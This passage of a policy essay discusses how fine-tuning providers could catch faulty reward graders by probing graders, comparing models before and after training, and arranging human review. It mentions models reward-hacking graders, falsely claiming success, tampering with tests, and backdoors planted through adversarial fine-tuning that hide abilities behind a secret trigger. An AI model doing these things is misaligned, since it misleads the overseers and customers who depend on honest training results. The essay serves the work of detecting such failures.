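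For example, a provider can score one answer against every example in the training file. In the forum's case, it would try "harmful" and "not harmful" on all 1,000 posts. That takes 2,000 grader calls, a quarter of what one pass of training needs with eight rollouts per post. A correct grader would reward "not harmful" 800 times, but this one rewards it 1,000 times. Without knowing what the labels mean, the provider can warn the customer that one answer earns full marks on every example.

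The only innocent explanation is that every example really has the same answer, in which case the data can't teach the model to tell cases apart.

This test wouldn't catch the invoice grader that accepts a list of amounts, because each invoice needs its own list. To catch it, a provider would have to add other trial answers, such as those suggested earlier for customers. No test of this kind would catch the support bot's grader, because its code has no bug.

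Running a grader is more useful than searching its source code for suspicious patterns. The bug described on the forum involves Python's `in` operator, which many correct graders also use, so a search that flagged every use of it would mostly produce false alarms.

Running the grader also works for some providers that can't see its code. Bedrock could send trial answers to the customer's Lambda function just as it sends the model's answers. It should ask the customer first, because the function may query a live database or call a paid model judge. Thinking Machines Lab can't call the graders that customers use with Tinker, but it could publish the tests as a program for customers to run on their own computers. Customers would then not have to share trade secrets.

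False alarms are the main reason to warn customers rather than block their jobs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 graders have a serious bug, and the checks catch 40 of them but also flag 10 percent of the 950 sound graders. The provider sends 135 warnings, of which 95 are wrong. If each takes half an hour to look into, customers spend about 48 hours in total on false alarms, which seems worthwhile to keep 40 customers from training on a broken reward. If the provider blocked all 135 jobs, 95 customers with working graders couldn't train.

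OpenAI's customers have already had this experience with safety checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer whose model planned data analysis says they retrained with a dataset and settings that had passed before, but the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer whose files OpenAI had rejected insists that they contained nothing forbidden and complains that OpenAI didn't explain what triggered the block. Customers may be wrong about their own data, but they can't find out if the provider doesn't explain why it blocked them.

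Customers may ignore warnings, especially if most are false. Providers can make this less likely by including the evidence. A customer is less likely to dismiss "Your grader gave the answer 'not harmful' full marks on all 1,000 posts" than a general notice about possible reward hacking.

The provider can also choose when to warn the customer. Microsoft already pauses an RFT job when its cost reaches $5,000, and the customer then decides whether to resume it or deploy the latest checkpoint. Results from the grader tests would help with that decision, though a warning before the job starts would save more money.

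### Testing the trained model instead

OpenAI and Microsoft come closest to the view that a provider should judge the trained model, not the grader. Both do this in practice, although neither argues in its documentation that graders don't matter.

There are good reasons to test the model's behavior. A bug in a grader does no harm if the model never exploits it, as with OpenAI's first medical grader, and a grader without bugs can still produce a harmful model, as with the support bot. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, a risk that Stanford's HAI research institute describes in a policy brief. A behavioral test can in principle catch these problems whatever their cause. The provider doesn't have to read anyone's code, and it can use the same test whether the grader runs on the provider's machines or in the customer's account.

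The standard tests are the weak point. None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers false claims of success, tampering with tests or letting threats through. Broader questions can also miss deception, as they did with OpenAI's hacking model. A customer's model may misbehave only on the customer's task, which a general test does not cover.

Someone who wants to cause harm can exploit this. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes attackers who use innocent-looking training data to produce a model that seems harmless in tests and reveals dangerous abilities only when given a secret trigger. The defenses it lists are data filters, tests of the trained model and moderation during use, much like those OpenAI and Microsoft describe. An accidental bug is easier to find because nobody has hidden it, so the provider only has to test the model on the right inputs.

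The customer has already supplied those inputs. A provider could run the original and the trained model on the customer's validation prompts and report the largest differences. If the forum's validation posts resembled its training posts, the original model would label 26 percent of them harmful and the trained model about 6 percent, while the moderators had labeled 20 percent harmful. The customer would see the problem if the provider reported these three figures together, and the provider wouldn't have to decide which labels are correct.

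This takes one answer per post from each of the two models, or 2,000 answers for 1,000 posts. A different grader must score them, because the customer's grader would rate the trained model at 0.998.

This comparison works best when the answer is a label or a number. For longer answers, the provider would need a model judge to describe what had changed, and the judge might miss a change or report one that didn't happen. Some of the changes will also be ones the customer wanted. If moderators had complained that the original model flagged too many jokes, a fall from 26 to 20 percent would be an improvement.

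Blocking a model because of such a comparison would therefore be a mistake, but the case for blocking is stronger when the model produces dangerous content. A model that gives instructions for self-harm is dangerous whatever the customer meant to train, and the provider can see that without understanding the task. For this reason, it makes sense that OpenAI currently blocks models for general harms and leaves task errors to the customer, although it could do much more to help customers find those errors.

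### Human review for high-risk uses

Some graders reward the wrong thing in a way that only an expert would notice. Suppose a bank trains a model to assess loan applications and rewards it for agreeing with its loan officers' past decisions. The code works, every trial answer gets the expected score, and the trained model behaves much like the officers. But if the officers treated applicants from some districts unfairly, the model would learn to do the same. Someone who knows lending has to judge whether the past decisions are a good standard.

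AWS comes closest to requiring such a review. Its Responsible AI Policy requires customers who use its services for consequential decisions to assess the risks and arrange suitable human oversight and testing. These are decisions that affect a person's rights, health or safety, such as medical diagnosis, hiring and lending. Customers also agree to give AWS information about their use on request. However, AWS leaves the review to the customer and doesn't ask for an outside reviewer.

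Nobody seems to have argued in print for outside review of RFT graders in particular. The argument would be that the author's colleagues share the same assumptions and deadlines, and the people affected, such as loan applicants, can't inspect the grader. A reviewer could sign a confidentiality agreement and work inside the customer's account, so the code wouldn't have to leave it.

Cost is a fair objection for small projects but a weak one for a bank, since reading 200 of the model's answers at three minutes each takes ten hours. Frequent retraining is a bigger obstacle, because no reviewer could keep up with a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does. It would be more practical to review the grader whenever someone changes it or its data source, and to rely on automatic comparisons in between.

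A review would also have caught the forum's bug. In a random sample of 50 posts, a reviewer would find about ten harmful ones, seven of which the trained model had let through. But the forum might not have been required to arrange a review. Its use of the model isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and it's debatable whether removing threats counts as a decision about safety under AWS's policy. Any rule limited to high-risk uses will miss some graders that matter.

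A provider that required a review before deployment would also lose some customers to open models. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how easily Tinker's customers can train open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab may also let them download the resulting weights, and it then can't control how they run the model. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions on the use of the company's own models, including modified versions, but these conditions don't reveal faulty graders.

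A duty to review high-risk models works better in law than in one provider's terms, because customers can avoid those terms by switching providers. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to the companies that sell or use the systems, so a bank can't avoid those duties by training its model elsewhere. A legal requirement is less necessary for automatic warnings, because a customer who wants a working model has little reason to leave a service that points out bugs.
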